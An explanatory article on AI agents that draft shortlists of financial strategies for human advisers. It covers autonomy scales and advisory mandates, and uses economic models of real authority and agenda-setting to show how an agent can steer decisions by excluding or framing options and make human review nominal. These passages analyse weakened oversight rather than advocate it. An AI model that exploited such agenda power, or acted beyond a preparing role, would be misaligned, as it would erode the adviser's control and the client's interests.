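# AI agents that prepare options for a human to decide, in wealth management and financial advice

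## What are these agents, and what work in financial advice do they take over?

Wealth management means advising people on their savings, investments, pensions, taxes and estates, or managing that money for them. Much of the work comes before anyone makes a recommendation. Someone has to collect the client's records, find out what the client wants, compare products, run projections and write up the results. Firms have begun to give some of this work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over several steps, using tools such as search, calculators and client databases.

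Some of these agents are *preparing agents*, which research the client's position and draft a few options (the *shortlist*) but have no authority to choose among them or carry them out. A person does both, usually the *adviser*, who is licensed, works for a regulated *firm* and makes the recommendation to the client. The firm often buys the agent from a software company, the *vendor*.

### Agents, chatbots and robo-advisers

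An AI agent carries out a task, whereas a chatbot answers a question, such as one about a pension rule, and leaves the adviser to decide what to do next. In Financial Reporter's *Will agentic AI finally shrink the advice gap?*, the UK software vendor intelliflo envisions an agent that prepares annual reviews. The adviser asks for a review in plain English, and the agent works out the steps and runs them, pulling together valuations, performance and whatever has changed since the last meeting.

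*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), similarly defines an agent as a system that acts on its environment with some autonomy and uses tools to reach specific goals. Mills warns that people now also apply the word "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. In his view, a genuine agent decides for itself how to approach the task, which tools to use and when to ask a person.

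Robo-advisers are older and much simpler. They place clients in model portfolios by fixed rules. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pursuit of AI-Driven Wealth Management*, an article from the days when Credit Suisse still ranked among the largest wealth managers, explains how Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services did it. The client filled in a risk questionnaire, and simple algebra turned the answers into percentages of shares and bonds, domestic and foreign. The service then ran Monte Carlo simulations, thousands of trials of how markets might go, to score how likely the client was to outlive the money. With algebra of that kind, two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio. (Wealthfront, a competitor that has sold its services only through software since 2011, reportedly used more AI in converting the answers, so the boundary is a little blurred.)

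A robo-adviser can only follow the steps its designers set. If a client has just divorced and the questionnaire has no box for it, the robo-adviser can't take the divorce into account. An agent can read the letter in which she mentions it and change its research accordingly. But current models may give different answers to similar questions, as Mills points out, and a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

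*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) sorts financial automation into three generations: algorithmic finance automated fixed rules, machine-learning finance automated predictions, and agentic finance automates whole workflows. Gong sees the change as more about how much of the job the software covers than how clever the model is, and expects supervised co-pilots to be the normal form for now. This is a conceptual argument, and the paper's small event study does not test it.

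### One piece of advice from start to finish

A hypothetical client is 58, has two old workplace pensions, some cash and a flat she lets to tenants, and would like to stop working at 62. Her adviser first finds out what she owns, owes, earns and spends. Much of this is paperwork, most of which an agent can take on. It can turn the recorded meeting into notes, read her statements, flag a missing valuation, and send and track the letters of authority that let the adviser obtain information from her pension providers. The vendor intelliflo claims, based on its own analysis, that its existing meeting assistant cuts the time spent on fact-finds and meeting reports by up to 85%, which is a best-case figure.

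Setting objectives is harder to hand over to software. An agent can pull a client's stated goals out of a transcript, such as retiring at 62. But she may not yet know whether she would rather work two more years than sell her flat, or how she would react if her pension fell by a fifth. She needs a conversation with the adviser to work that out.

The agent's main job is to research and draft strategies. It compares funds and charges across providers, checks the tax on selling the flat and projects her income under different assumptions. Then it writes up a shortlist of, say, three strategies: merging the pensions and saving more until 62; selling the flat and investing the proceeds; or going part-time and retiring fully at 65.

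The adviser makes the recommendation and must meet the legal requirement of suitability, which means the recommendation must fit the client's objectives, finances, knowledge and tolerance for risk. A plan with correct arithmetic can still be unsuitable, for instance if it puts most of a client's money into shares when she could not absorb a large loss. An agent may do the clerical work, such as drafting the suitability letter, which tells the client why the recommendation fits. Mills gives this drafting as an example of AI at its least autonomous, when it is only a tool for the adviser.

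The client then decides whether to consent, and a preparing agent has no part in that decision. If she consents, the next step is execution, which includes submitting forms, transfers and trades. An agent that submits these is no longer a preparing agent, even if its vendor calls it one.

Once the plan is running, the adviser reviews it from time to time, and the agent again does the research. *Agentic AI moves advisory firms beyond the chatbot, executives say* (Greenberg, 2026) gives an estate-planning example from Gene Farrell, chief executive of the software company Vanilla. An agent goes through all of an adviser's clients and flags a rental property left outside a trust, or a change in a state's estate tax. The adviser decides which findings to share with the client.

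Farrell and the two other technology executives Greenberg interviewed agree on roughly this split. The back office and its software handle data gathering, reconciliation, document review, monitoring and first drafts, while people continue to give advice and have the difficult conversations. All three executives sell to advisers, who would probably not welcome a different answer.

### Advisory and discretionary mandates

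The client in the example made the final decision because she had given her adviser an advisory mandate. A mandate is the agreement that sets out who may make decisions about the client's money. Under an advisory mandate, the client must consent to each recommendation before it is carried out. Under a discretionary mandate, she agrees limits at the start, such as no more than 60% in shares and no tobacco companies, and the manager then buys and sells within them without asking her.

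The mandate therefore determines who decides on the agent's shortlist. Under an advisory mandate, the adviser chooses what to recommend and the client then accepts or refuses it, possibly without seeing the options the adviser dropped. Under a discretionary mandate, the manager is the only human who decides on a given trade. The client authorised this when she signed the mandate, and she reads about the trade afterwards. If the manager approves a bad proposal from the agent, no second person has to approve it before it reaches her account.

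Vanguard's service came close to the advisory pattern, though it used much older technology. The system recommended rebalancing a portfolio or selling holdings at a loss to reduce tax. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, both the adviser and the client reviewed each recommendation before it was carried out.

### Tools that draft and agents that act

The trade press tends to reserve the word "agentic" for software that takes action. Burton (2026), in *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails*, treats note-takers as the first stage of adoption among RIAs (registered investment advisers, US firms that give investment advice for a fee) and agents that take action as the next. An agent that prepares options does not fit neatly into either stage, because it chooses its own steps but only produces a draft.

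Lisa Salvi of Schwab Advisor Services offered Burton a more practical distinction, based on whether the agent may read, write or delete data. These permissions matter even when the agent cannot trade. An agent that can only read client records may mislead an adviser with a poor draft, and one that can also write to them may corrupt the records used for future advice. For the most part, Salvi would not start with client data, and she wants a human to review every use.

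Vendors increasingly let the firm decide how much an agent can do without approval. intelliflo is building three modes, and a firm will choose one for each task. In the first, the adviser reviews everything and carries it out. In the second, the agent prepares an action and waits for approval. In the third, the agent completes low-risk steps that the firm has approved in advance and reports back. Other products mostly do preparatory work. Burton describes one of these, Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors, as help with meeting preparation, portfolio analysis and compliance checks.

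Products that consumers use without an adviser also differ in whether they wait for a person's approval before acting. Penny, an assistant from the Canadian company Wealthsimple, sets up transfers and trades but needs the client's approval to complete them, according to BetaKit's *Wealthsimple unveils AI assistant and major product expansion in latest showcase*. The company planned a broad release for late 2026 or early 2027. In the US, Mills reports, the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own agents, which execute trading strategies based on criteria the customer has set.

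Large institutions have mostly used agents for administration. The US bank BNY has deployed 160 "digital employees", each with a badge number and a human manager, alongside more than 48,000 human staff, according to The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, found that in July major US banks were assigning agents to roles in trading, treasury and wealth management, with advisory functions next.

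### How far adoption has gone

Most surveys from 2026 find that a majority of advisers use AI for something. In May, the polling company Morning Consult and the brokerage Edward Jones surveyed 201 US advisers, and 82% said they already used it in their practice, Greenberg reports. The Financial Planning Standards Board, a professional body, surveyed over 8,000 planners in 37 countries. It found that eight in ten firms used AI or planned to within 12 months, up from six in ten in 2025, according to DT Next's *Eight in ten financial planners expect AI adoption within a year*. The research company ISS Market Intelligence counted 87% of advisers as using AI or intending to. These last two figures overstate current use because they include those who only plan to use AI.

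Two companies that sell software to advisers surveyed the UK advice profession in 2026 and reported very different levels of AI use. One of them, intelliflo, found 74%, up from 43% a year earlier. The other, Dynamic Planner, found 41%, according to Professional Adviser's *Advice professionals using AI up 46% since 2025* (2026); a 46% rise to that level implies a starting point of about 28%. Growth during the year can't plausibly explain the gap, so the two companies probably reached different kinds of firm or asked different questions. The upward trend is believable, and Randall (2026), in *Advisors grow more confident in client retirement readiness, survey finds*, reported in November that a quarterly US survey showed adoption still climbing, but the level of UK adoption remains uncertain within a wide range.

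Advisers still used AI mostly for administrative tasks, such as meeting notes, in a Vanguard and Escalent survey that Williams covered in *Advisors want more client time. Is AI actually giving it to them?* (2026). According to Salvi, almost half use it for marketing content. ISS Market Intelligence's figures show that 58% of advisers use AI to summarise information and 42% use it in investment research. Investment research is the closest of these uses to preparing options for a human to decide, though asking a chatbot about a fund would presumably count as research too. Research by Cerulli Associates suggests that many registered investment advisers (RIAs) have a long way to go with AI, as Shaw reported in *AI fuels some RIA hiring plans, dampens others* (2026). Lauren Wilkinson of Vanguard told Rogers, in *AI adoption may be rising, but advisors still 'scratching the surface'* (2026), that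 firms will have to move from assisting with tasks to automating them.

None of these figures shows how many advisers have an agent draft strategies for clients. The closest figures come from a 2026 survey of all kinds of financial firms by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited by Mills, in which 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level. More than half of respondents were piloting or deploying agentic AI, though most of that deployment was limited in scope and subject to human oversight. Two years earlier, such systems hardly appeared in comparable surveys. In financial advice, AI is probably now a common drafting tool, while agents that prepare options for advisers are probably still at an early stage.

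### What consumers want from it

Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, according to the Mills Review. The figure comes from an FCA survey of May 2024, in which 8.6% of people had received advice on investments, pensions or retirement planning in the previous 12 months. The FCA's *More people have bank accounts* adds that another 17% had used government-backed guidance services. Vendors argue that agents can help more people get advice by freeing advisers' time, and in intelliflo's survey 66% of advice professionals said they would serve more clients if they had more time. The time savings have been modest so far by one measure, as 9% of advisers in Schwab's benchmarking data had avoided a hire because of AI.

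The review's other headline figure is that 1 in 5 UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them. The figure comes from an April 2026 survey in which Yonder Consulting described three imaginary services to 5,026 people with a day-to-day bank account and asked how likely they would be to use each one if it were available now.

| What the AI would do | Would definitely or probably use it |
|---|---|
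| Review documents, data and accounts, and make recommendations | 36% |
| Review them and take actions, asking permission each time | 30% |
| Act on its own, on pre-set instructions or goals | 20% |

Willingness falls as the AI gets more authority, which favours systems that leave the choice to a person. One participant in the FCA's focus groups in London and Leeds said, "I don't mind suggestions… but at the end of the day, it's my decision." But 36% is still a minority, and 24% of respondents said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services. Actual use is lower than stated willingness. Of the people who manage any personal finances, 16% use AI to help, mainly for information or suggestions. Among those who review investments, 20% do.

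In all three of Yonder's hypothetical services, the AI works directly for the consumer. An adviser who uses an agent in the back office offers a different service, and these percentages don't measure its popularity.

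## What does it mean to prepare options without choosing among them?

Actual products are harder to sort than the three hypothetical services in Yonder's survey. An agent may show an adviser three strategies and mark one as the best, show her only one, or carry out its plan unless she objects by a deadline. In all these cases, a vendor could truthfully claim that a human has the final say. To define a preparing agent exactly, it helps to look at which parts of the decision the human still makes.

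### Four stages of a decision

Engineers described similar arrangements long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own AI agents by risk. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

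For the 58-year-old client with two pensions and a flat, the adviser's agent acquires information when it fetches each pension's value and charges. It analyses the information when it works out the tax on selling the flat and projects her income from 62. It also does some of the selecting by narrowing many conceivable plans to three. The adviser and the client do the rest, and the agent carries nothing out. A preparing agent is therefore highly automated in acquisition and analysis, partly automated in selection and not automated in execution.

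A simple rebalancing program has almost the opposite profile from an agent that prepares options. It collects little data beyond prices, does some arithmetic and places the trades itself. The two might get the same rating on a single scale from "manual" to "automatic", even though only the program can move the client's money.

Analysis and selection overlap. To project the client's income, the agent has to assume a growth rate, and a high rate favours selling the flat and investing the proceeds. If the agent picks the rate, it has started selecting during the analysis. An adviser who wants to keep the choice needs to see such assumptions as well as the finished strategies.

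Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An adviser who used to build strategies now reads and compares ones she didn't build, which may not be easier.

### Five levels, named for the user's role

A newer scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), starts from the person rather than the task. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and it names each of its five levels after the user's role. To compare the levels, the paper describes how an agent with the same model and tools would work at each one when asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The table below applies the paper's levels and controls to the retirement example.

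| Level and user's role | How the agent would work on the retirement plan | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The adviser plans the work and asks for pieces of it, such as a summary of a pension statement | The whole plan; the agent acts only when she asks or approves |
| 2. Collaborator | They split the work: the agent compares funds while the adviser works out the tax on the flat | She can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
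| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks whether the client would part with the flat | She can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to edit or take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent settles on a strategy, fills in the forms and stops for a signature | She approves or refuses consequential steps, and can say beforehand which steps need approval |
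| 5. Observer | The agent moves the pensions and invests the money | She can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, which they use to mean how well an agent performs on benchmarks. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weaker one can run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined task. If the two are separate, a wealth management firm can upgrade to a better model to improve its research and still leave the choice to the adviser.

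Feng and colleagues also want to measure autonomy separately from capability, because a benchmark that scores finished tasks doesn't measure how much help the agent asked for. In their proposed test, the agent first works alone. If it misses the pass mark, a standby user adds approvals, then feedback, then closer collaboration, and the agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass. But the level still seems to depend on capability too, since an agent that is too weak to pass alone could get the same level as one that stops because its developers told it to wait. A firm checking that an agent only prepares options would probably learn more from a list of the systems the agent can write to than from this kind of score.

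Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent at the approver level might therefore get its approvals from other software, but a preparing agent by definition leaves the choice to a person. The five levels also have no obvious place for the client, who doesn't normally use the adviser's software but makes the final decision under an advisory mandate.

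### Between consultant and approver

A preparing agent is at the consultant level while it does the research. It plans the work, runs it over many steps and asks the adviser for what only she knows, such as how the client reacted to the last market fall. Feng and colleagues put Gemini Deep Research, Google's tool for researching a question and writing a report, at this level based on its public release as of June 2025.

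Once the shortlist is ready, the adviser is closer to an approver, since nothing consequential happens until she decides. But an approver is usually asked to confirm an answer the agent has already chosen. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an approver-level agent picks a format for a report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a consultant-level agent may ask what the user needs from the report. An agent that prepares a shortlist falls between the two, because it narrows the answers without choosing one.

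The fit is imperfect. Advisers can often edit a draft strategy directly, which Feng and colleagues associate with the collaborator level. People also still make the choices that depend on the client's preferences, as they do at the operator level. A single level describes the user's role across a whole task, but an adviser may have one role during the research and another at the decision. The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues can describe both roles.

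### Who is the consultant?

Mills uses Feng and colleagues' five levels to describe how AI may change retail finance by 2030. He doesn't predict that every use of AI will pass through all five. However, his review is inconsistent about the consultant level, which matters most for an agent that prepares options.

The executive summary reads: "As a consultant, AI compares options and recommends, while the human decides." Taken literally, this makes the AI the consultant. But a few pages later the human is the consultant, and a diagram describes the level as "AI leads, human gives guidance". The diagram's example is an AI that builds a plan for switching products and asks the customer for preferences.

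Some of this is loose grammar. The same summary includes the sentence "As an approver, AI prepares actions that the human authorises", where the approver must be the human. But the two accounts of the consultant level also divide the work differently, since the human decides in one and only guides in the other. A later table in the review returns to "AI recommends, human decides". In its financial advice example, the AI compares products across the whole market and recommends, while the adviser directs the work and signs it off. In the lending example at the same level, the AI recommends decisions on specialist and small-business loans, and underwriters guide the edge cases. It is unclear who decides the ordinary cases.

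Other writers also use "consultant" in both senses. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* follows Feng and colleagues, so the agent leads and consults the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, also covers an older scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is the consultant and takes a substantive role only when a human calls on it. Morris and colleagues place "consultant" at level 2, one step below "collaborator", while Feng and colleagues place it at level 3, one step above. Mills cites Morris and colleagues as well, in a passage on artificial general intelligence, so he may have mixed up the two scales, though this is only a guess.

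The difference matters because "consultant" usually means someone who advises and leaves the decision to someone else. Suppose the agent asks the adviser whether her client would sell the flat, and she types "probably not". The agent rules out selling, decides on merging the pensions and prepares the transfer. If the adviser is the consultant, she has given her opinion and the agent has made the decision. If the agent is the consultant, it has gone beyond its role, because the adviser was supposed to choose.

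Suppose the firm had told its board that the tool works "at the consultant level", and the client later complains. The firm may say that the adviser decided, but its records show only that she answered a question. It would be clearer to drop the word "consultant" and tell the board who picks the strategy and whether the agent can proceed before that person has chosen.

### The acts inside "selecting"

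"Picks the strategy" covers several different acts. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* is an experimental study of people who share a control task with a computer. It separates generating options, selecting the "optimal" one and implementing it, and any of these functions can be assigned to the human, the computer or both. For a shortlist, it helps to divide selection further, into six acts.

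Suppose the agent *generates* twelve strategies for the client, then *excludes* nine, perhaps because they cost too much or leave her short of cash. *Ranking* puts the remaining three in order on some measure, such as her projected income at 70. *Recommending* means telling the adviser which one to take. This is a bigger step because it requires a view on how much the client cares about income compared with, for example, keeping the flat. *Setting a default* determines what happens if nobody acts. *Committing* makes one strategy binding, so that forms go out and trades begin.

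(The recommendation in this list goes from the agent to the adviser. The adviser's own recommendation to the client comes later.)

An agent that prepares options generates possible strategies and excludes some of them. It may also rank and recommend strategies, but it never commits the client to one, and the only default it may set is that nothing changes. A firm can therefore check that nothing happens to the client's money until a person acts, and that this person has at least two strategies to choose between.

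An agent can meet both conditions and still do four of the six acts. Excluding is the least visible of them, because the adviser never sees the omitted strategy and so can't choose it. The agent may therefore gain some of the *real authority*, meaning effective control over a decision rather than the formal right to make it.

### Five hard cases

An unranked list of three strategies clearly meets both conditions. The adviser can pick any of the three, combine two, correct an assumption, ask for a fourth or reject them all. She can't consider a strategy the agent excluded unless she thinks of it herself or the agent shows her what it dropped. But few lists are entirely unranked. One strategy has to come first on the page, and if each has a projected income next to it, most readers will rank them within seconds.

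An agent that marks one strategy "recommended" is still only preparing options, because the adviser can change as much as before, although the agent now performs one more of the six acts. Experiments on reviewers could test whether advisers accept such a mark too readily, but the definition doesn't depend on the result. The design of the screen may matter as much as the mark. If the software has already ticked the recommended strategy and a single button sends it on, the agent comes close to setting a default. Nothing happens if the adviser ignores the page, but if she clicks without reading, the agent's pick goes through. It would be safer to make her tick the box herself and to tell her which measure the agent used, because the best strategy for income at 70 could be the worst one for a client who wants to keep her flat.

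If the agent presents a single plan, the adviser can accept or reject it but can't choose what replaces it. She can always leave things as they are, but for this client that may be worse than a mediocre plan, and if she rejects the plan she has to start again or wait for another. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of out-of-the-loop work, along with passively monitoring a machine. They were writing about control systems, which move much faster than pension advice, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

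Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that needs only one simple approval to act poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs none. A single plan therefore falls outside the strict definition of preparing options. So does intelliflo's middle mode, in which the agent prepares an action and waits for approval, when there is only one action to approve. The adviser regains a choice if she can edit the plan or send it back with an instruction such as "show me a version in which the client keeps the flat".

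A plan that runs unless someone objects within 48 hours fails the other condition. The agent has set a default, and once the deadline passes it commits without anyone having acted. Until then the adviser can stop the plan, or change it if the software allows edits. Afterwards she can only try to undo it, which may mean paying to trade back, or may be impossible if a pension has already moved. Her silence is also hard to interpret, because she may have agreed with the plan or been on holiday. The design doesn't fit an advisory mandate, because the client never has to agree to the plan.

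The 48-hour plan puts the human somewhere between approver and observer on Feng and colleagues' scale. An approver has to say yes before the agent takes a consequential step, while an observer can only switch the agent off. Someone with 48 hours to object can block one plan and leave the agent running, so she has more control than an observer, provided she reads the notice in time.

The last case is an agent that rebalances within preset bands. Suppose a client and her adviser agree to hold 60% of her portfolio in shares, and to let the agent trade whenever the figure drifts below 55% or above 65%. They can change the target or the bands, or switch the agent off, at any time. But they can't prevent a particular trade unless they are watching, and reversing it afterwards costs money. The agent commits the client to each trade, so it isn't a preparing agent, even though people chose the limits.

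The two versions of the five levels differ again here. The rebalancing agent fits Mills's top level well, because his observer sets boundaries in advance and steps in when the system moves outside them. At the top level of Feng and colleagues, the user can't provide any input once the agent is running. An agent with adjustable bands would be closer to their approver level, where the user can specify conditions beforehand, although it doesn't ask anyone to approve the trades.

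How much a rebalancing agent decides depends on what its bands leave unspecified. If the rule states exactly which fund to sell and how much, the people who wrote the rule made the choice, and the software only executes it. Such an agent may do less selecting than one that cuts twelve strategies to three, although only the rebalancing agent moves money. If it can choose which funds to trade and when, it is in much the same position as a human manager with a discretionary mandate.

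Changing a setting can move the same product from one of these cases to another. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the developer renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or working environment change. Renewal would be needed, for example, if a firm gave its preparing agent a tool for submitting transfers and let the agent use it without approval. The agent would no longer be only preparing options, even though the model, the screen and the product's name were the same.

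## How much does the agent decide through what it puts on the list?

When an agent shows an adviser three of twelve possible strategies, she still makes the choice, but the agent has already decided which ones she compares. How much this matters depends on how often she looks beyond the list and on what the agent's designers told it to aim for. Economists have studied similar arrangements for decades, mainly among managers and voters, and a paper from October 2026 applies some of their ideas to AI in wealth management.

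### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how one person can have formal authority over a decision while another has real authority. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives may approve whatever their divisions propose.

"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a boss and a subordinate who both try to find out what several possible projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves his proposal, because otherwise she would have to choose without knowing what the projects are worth. He then has real authority over the choice, even though she could have overruled him.

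The same reasoning works with an adviser as the boss and an AI agent as the subordinate. Suppose she works through one plan in five independently and follows the agent on the rest. She has formal authority over every plan, but the agent has real authority over four in five. (This assumes that the agent always has something to propose. If it found nothing in a tenth of cases, its share would be 72%.)

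The agent's real authority does no harm when it proposes what the adviser would have chosen anyway. Suppose the two agree on nine plans in ten. Out of 100 plans, the adviser examines 20 and changes 2. Another 8 that she would have changed are among the 80 she doesn't examine, and they go to clients unchanged.

If a firm counted how often the adviser overruled the agent, it would record 2 plans in 100. It would record the same number for another adviser who examined all 100 plans from an agent that was right 98 times, so a low count is hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as one way to measure real authority, but they would correct the count for subordinates who don't propose what they expect the boss to reject. An AI agent could distort the count in a similar way if its vendor tuned it on past rejections. It might then leave out strategies the adviser usually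 refuses, including one that would suit the next client.

### Why a more reliable agent gains authority

The boss in this model weighs the effort of finding out against what she expects to gain, which is less when the subordinate is usually right.

Suppose, for illustration, that the right plan is worth €10,000 to a client and a wrong one leaves her no better or worse off. If the agent picks the right plan 90% of the time, an independent check is worth €1,000 per plan on average. At 99%, a check is worth €100. An adviser whose checks cost €300 each should therefore check every plan from the weaker agent and none from the stronger one. The stronger agent then has real authority over all its plans, which is reasonable for the client on these figures.

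Skipping the check stops being reasonable if a wrong plan can do serious damage. If a wrong plan would cost the client €50,000, perhaps because she sold her flat too early, a check on the stronger agent is worth €600 and the adviser should go back to checking. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the boss can safely approve proposals she hasn't examined because even one that doesn't suit her is no worse than doing nothing. An adviser can't assume this, because a bad financial plan can leave the client worse off than doing nothing.

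Bosses also approve more without checking when they supervise many people or have to decide quickly. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. An adviser who first thinks about a case when the shortlist arrives, two days before a tax deadline, is in much the same position. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this problem "real machine authority" when a person oversees a machine across so many situations that her judgement gets worse.

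When a boss is overloaded, human subordinates expect to be overruled less often, so they work harder to find good projects. For this reason, Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best arrangement always overloads the boss to some extent. An AI agent presumably doesn't search harder because its reviewer is busy, so a firm that doubles an adviser's client list can serve more people but gives up control without gaining any initiative from the agent.

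The adviser's effort still depends on incentives. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choice fits the organisation's aims better, but the organisation may need the person to make the effort to learn what the options are worth. In that case, the organisation is more likely to let the person decide, invest less in the AI's reliability, and adopt an AI that may be biased. An article about the model from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the risk that people make too little effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

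This is a reason for a wealth management firm to leave the choice to the adviser. The advice to spend less on reliability is harder to accept, because clients would get worse preparation in order to keep their adviser attentive. Paying advisers to check carefully might be better, though the firm would first need a way to observe how carefully they check.

### An offer the client can only accept or refuse

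The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model loses control because she lacks information. But someone who knows exactly what she wants can also lose control if another person decides what to offer her. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this in votes on local budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass, and voters who would prefer a moderate one may accept a large one if the fallback is bad enough.

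The model can be adapted to a single client. Suppose she holds 20% of her portfolio in shares and would be best served by 50%, while the agent's objective favours 75%. The agent offers 75% or no change. If she wants to be as close to 50% as possible, she accepts, because 75% is 25 points away and her current 20% is 30 points away. More generally, she accepts any offer at least as close to 50% as her current 20%.

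| Client's current holding in shares | Proposals she would accept | Proposal closest to the agent's 75% | Distance from her best, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% to 80% | 75% | 25 |
| 30% | 30% to 70% | 70% | 20 |
| 40% | 40% to 60% | 60% | 10 |
| 45% | 45% to 55% | 55% | 5 |
| 50% | 50% only | 50% | 0 |

(The table follows Romer and Rosenthal in assuming that she says yes when a proposal is exactly as good as no change.)

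A client who starts from a poor position is therefore the easiest to steer. Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern for budgets. They concluded that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without their approval, a result they admit looks perverse. If every tax needs approval, the fallback may be no public service at all, and the official can use that threat to pass a very large budget. Similarly, the right to refuse a plan gives little protection to a client whose savings have sat in cash for years.

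If someone adds 50% to the list, she takes it and the agent's power disappears. But adding options only helps if they are closer to what she wants. If the agent offered 75%, 85% and 95%, she would still end up at 75%. So requiring a preparing agent to offer at least two strategies doesn't by itself limit its power. A firm would also need to check how far apart the strategies are and whether they all lie on the same side of what the client needs.

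Under an advisory mandate, the agent may make one of these offers to the adviser, who then makes another to the client. Advisers had this kind of power long before AI. A good adviser who knows that her client needs about 50% can correct the agent's list before the client sees it. If she forwards the 75% plan without checking it, the client is even less likely to find the alternative.

In practice an agent might have less power than the table suggests. The table treats too many shares and too few as equally bad, but if the client minded an excess twice as much as a shortfall, she would accept nothing above 65%. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process, and that its predictions depend on what each side wants and knows and on the rules they follow. The client in the example knows that 50% would suit her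 best. Many real clients don't know what would suit them best, and adding 50% to the list won't help a client who can't recognise it as the best choice.

Repeated proposals can give even more power to whoever makes them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who adapts each new proposal to the result of the previous vote. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many realistic settings, the proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point. The result is for a legislature, where different majorities can pass different steps. A single client with settled preferences is safer, because each step has to be at least as good for her as the last. Trustees who disagree about a family's money might be more exposed.

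### Whose interests are in the objective?

The example assumed that the agent's objective favours 75%. A firm could give an agent such an objective without intending harm, for instance by scoring strategies partly on fee income when it earns more from share funds than from cash.

*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) models how these interests enter the AI's instructions. In the model, the client delegates to a wealth manager, meaning whoever advises her or runs her portfolio, and the manager delegates to the AI and writes its instructions.

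Economists who model delegation often study how to pay someone whose effort is hard to observe. Kurz and colleagues assume that the AI has no interests of its own and doesn't hold back effort, so instead of setting pay, the manager writes a specification that contains an objective, the alternatives the AI may recommend, and rules about the information it may use. If the AI follows its specification perfectly and still recommends a poor plan, the fault lies in what the manager wrote or what the client left out.

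Information can get lost at both steps of the chain. In one example, an entrepreneur has €4 million from selling a business and may owe a payment within the year. Portfolio A keeps €0.4 million available, B keeps €1.2 million and C keeps €2 million. B scores best if she owes €0.2 million, but only C can cover a payment of €1.8 million. An AI that doesn't know the amount receives the same input in both cases, so however capable it is, it can't guarantee the best portfolio for both. It could choose C to be safe, but the rules in the example require it to know the amount before it recommends a portfolio.

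The AI chooses a portfolio together with a level of service, such as standard or specialist. It scores each combination twice. The client's score may include return, liquidity and security, and the manager's may include service quality, staff costs and profit. Before comparing any scores, the AI removes every combination that breaks the law, the client's mandate or a limit on risk. It also removes any that would leave either party worse off than a chosen reference service. It then picks the remaining combination with the highest value of:

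λ × client's score + (1 − λ) × manager's score

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The formula picks the client's best combination when λ is close to 1 and the manager's when it is close to 0. The client can't tell from the recommendation alone whether λ is high or low.

Kurz and colleagues argue that if the manager's score were left out of the objective, the manager's interests would still enter through the alternatives the firm offers, the levels of service it provides and how much review each case gets. Nobody reviewing the objective would see this trade-off, because the firm would have made it before the AI compared any options. This is again the agenda-setter's power, but here the firm holds it, and the AI may be entirely faithful to the client.

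Kurz and colleagues propose writing down both scores and the weight, λ, and having someone independent of the commercial choice review them. This makes the trade-off easier to challenge than if it were hidden, but it also gives the manager's profit a formal place in advice that should serve the client. They leave the value of λ to each mandate. Legal duties on conflicts of interest limit what a firm may do, and they treat those duties as constraints that come before the formula.

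The weight on the client, λ, is also easy to misread. In the simulation, one point of client score equals 10% of the client's initial wealth, while one point of manager score equals 1%, so before weighting, a euro for the manager counts ten times as much as a euro for the client. Even when λ is 0.90, a euro for the manager counts as much as 1.11 euros for the client. The client's euro counts for more only when λ exceeds about 0.91.

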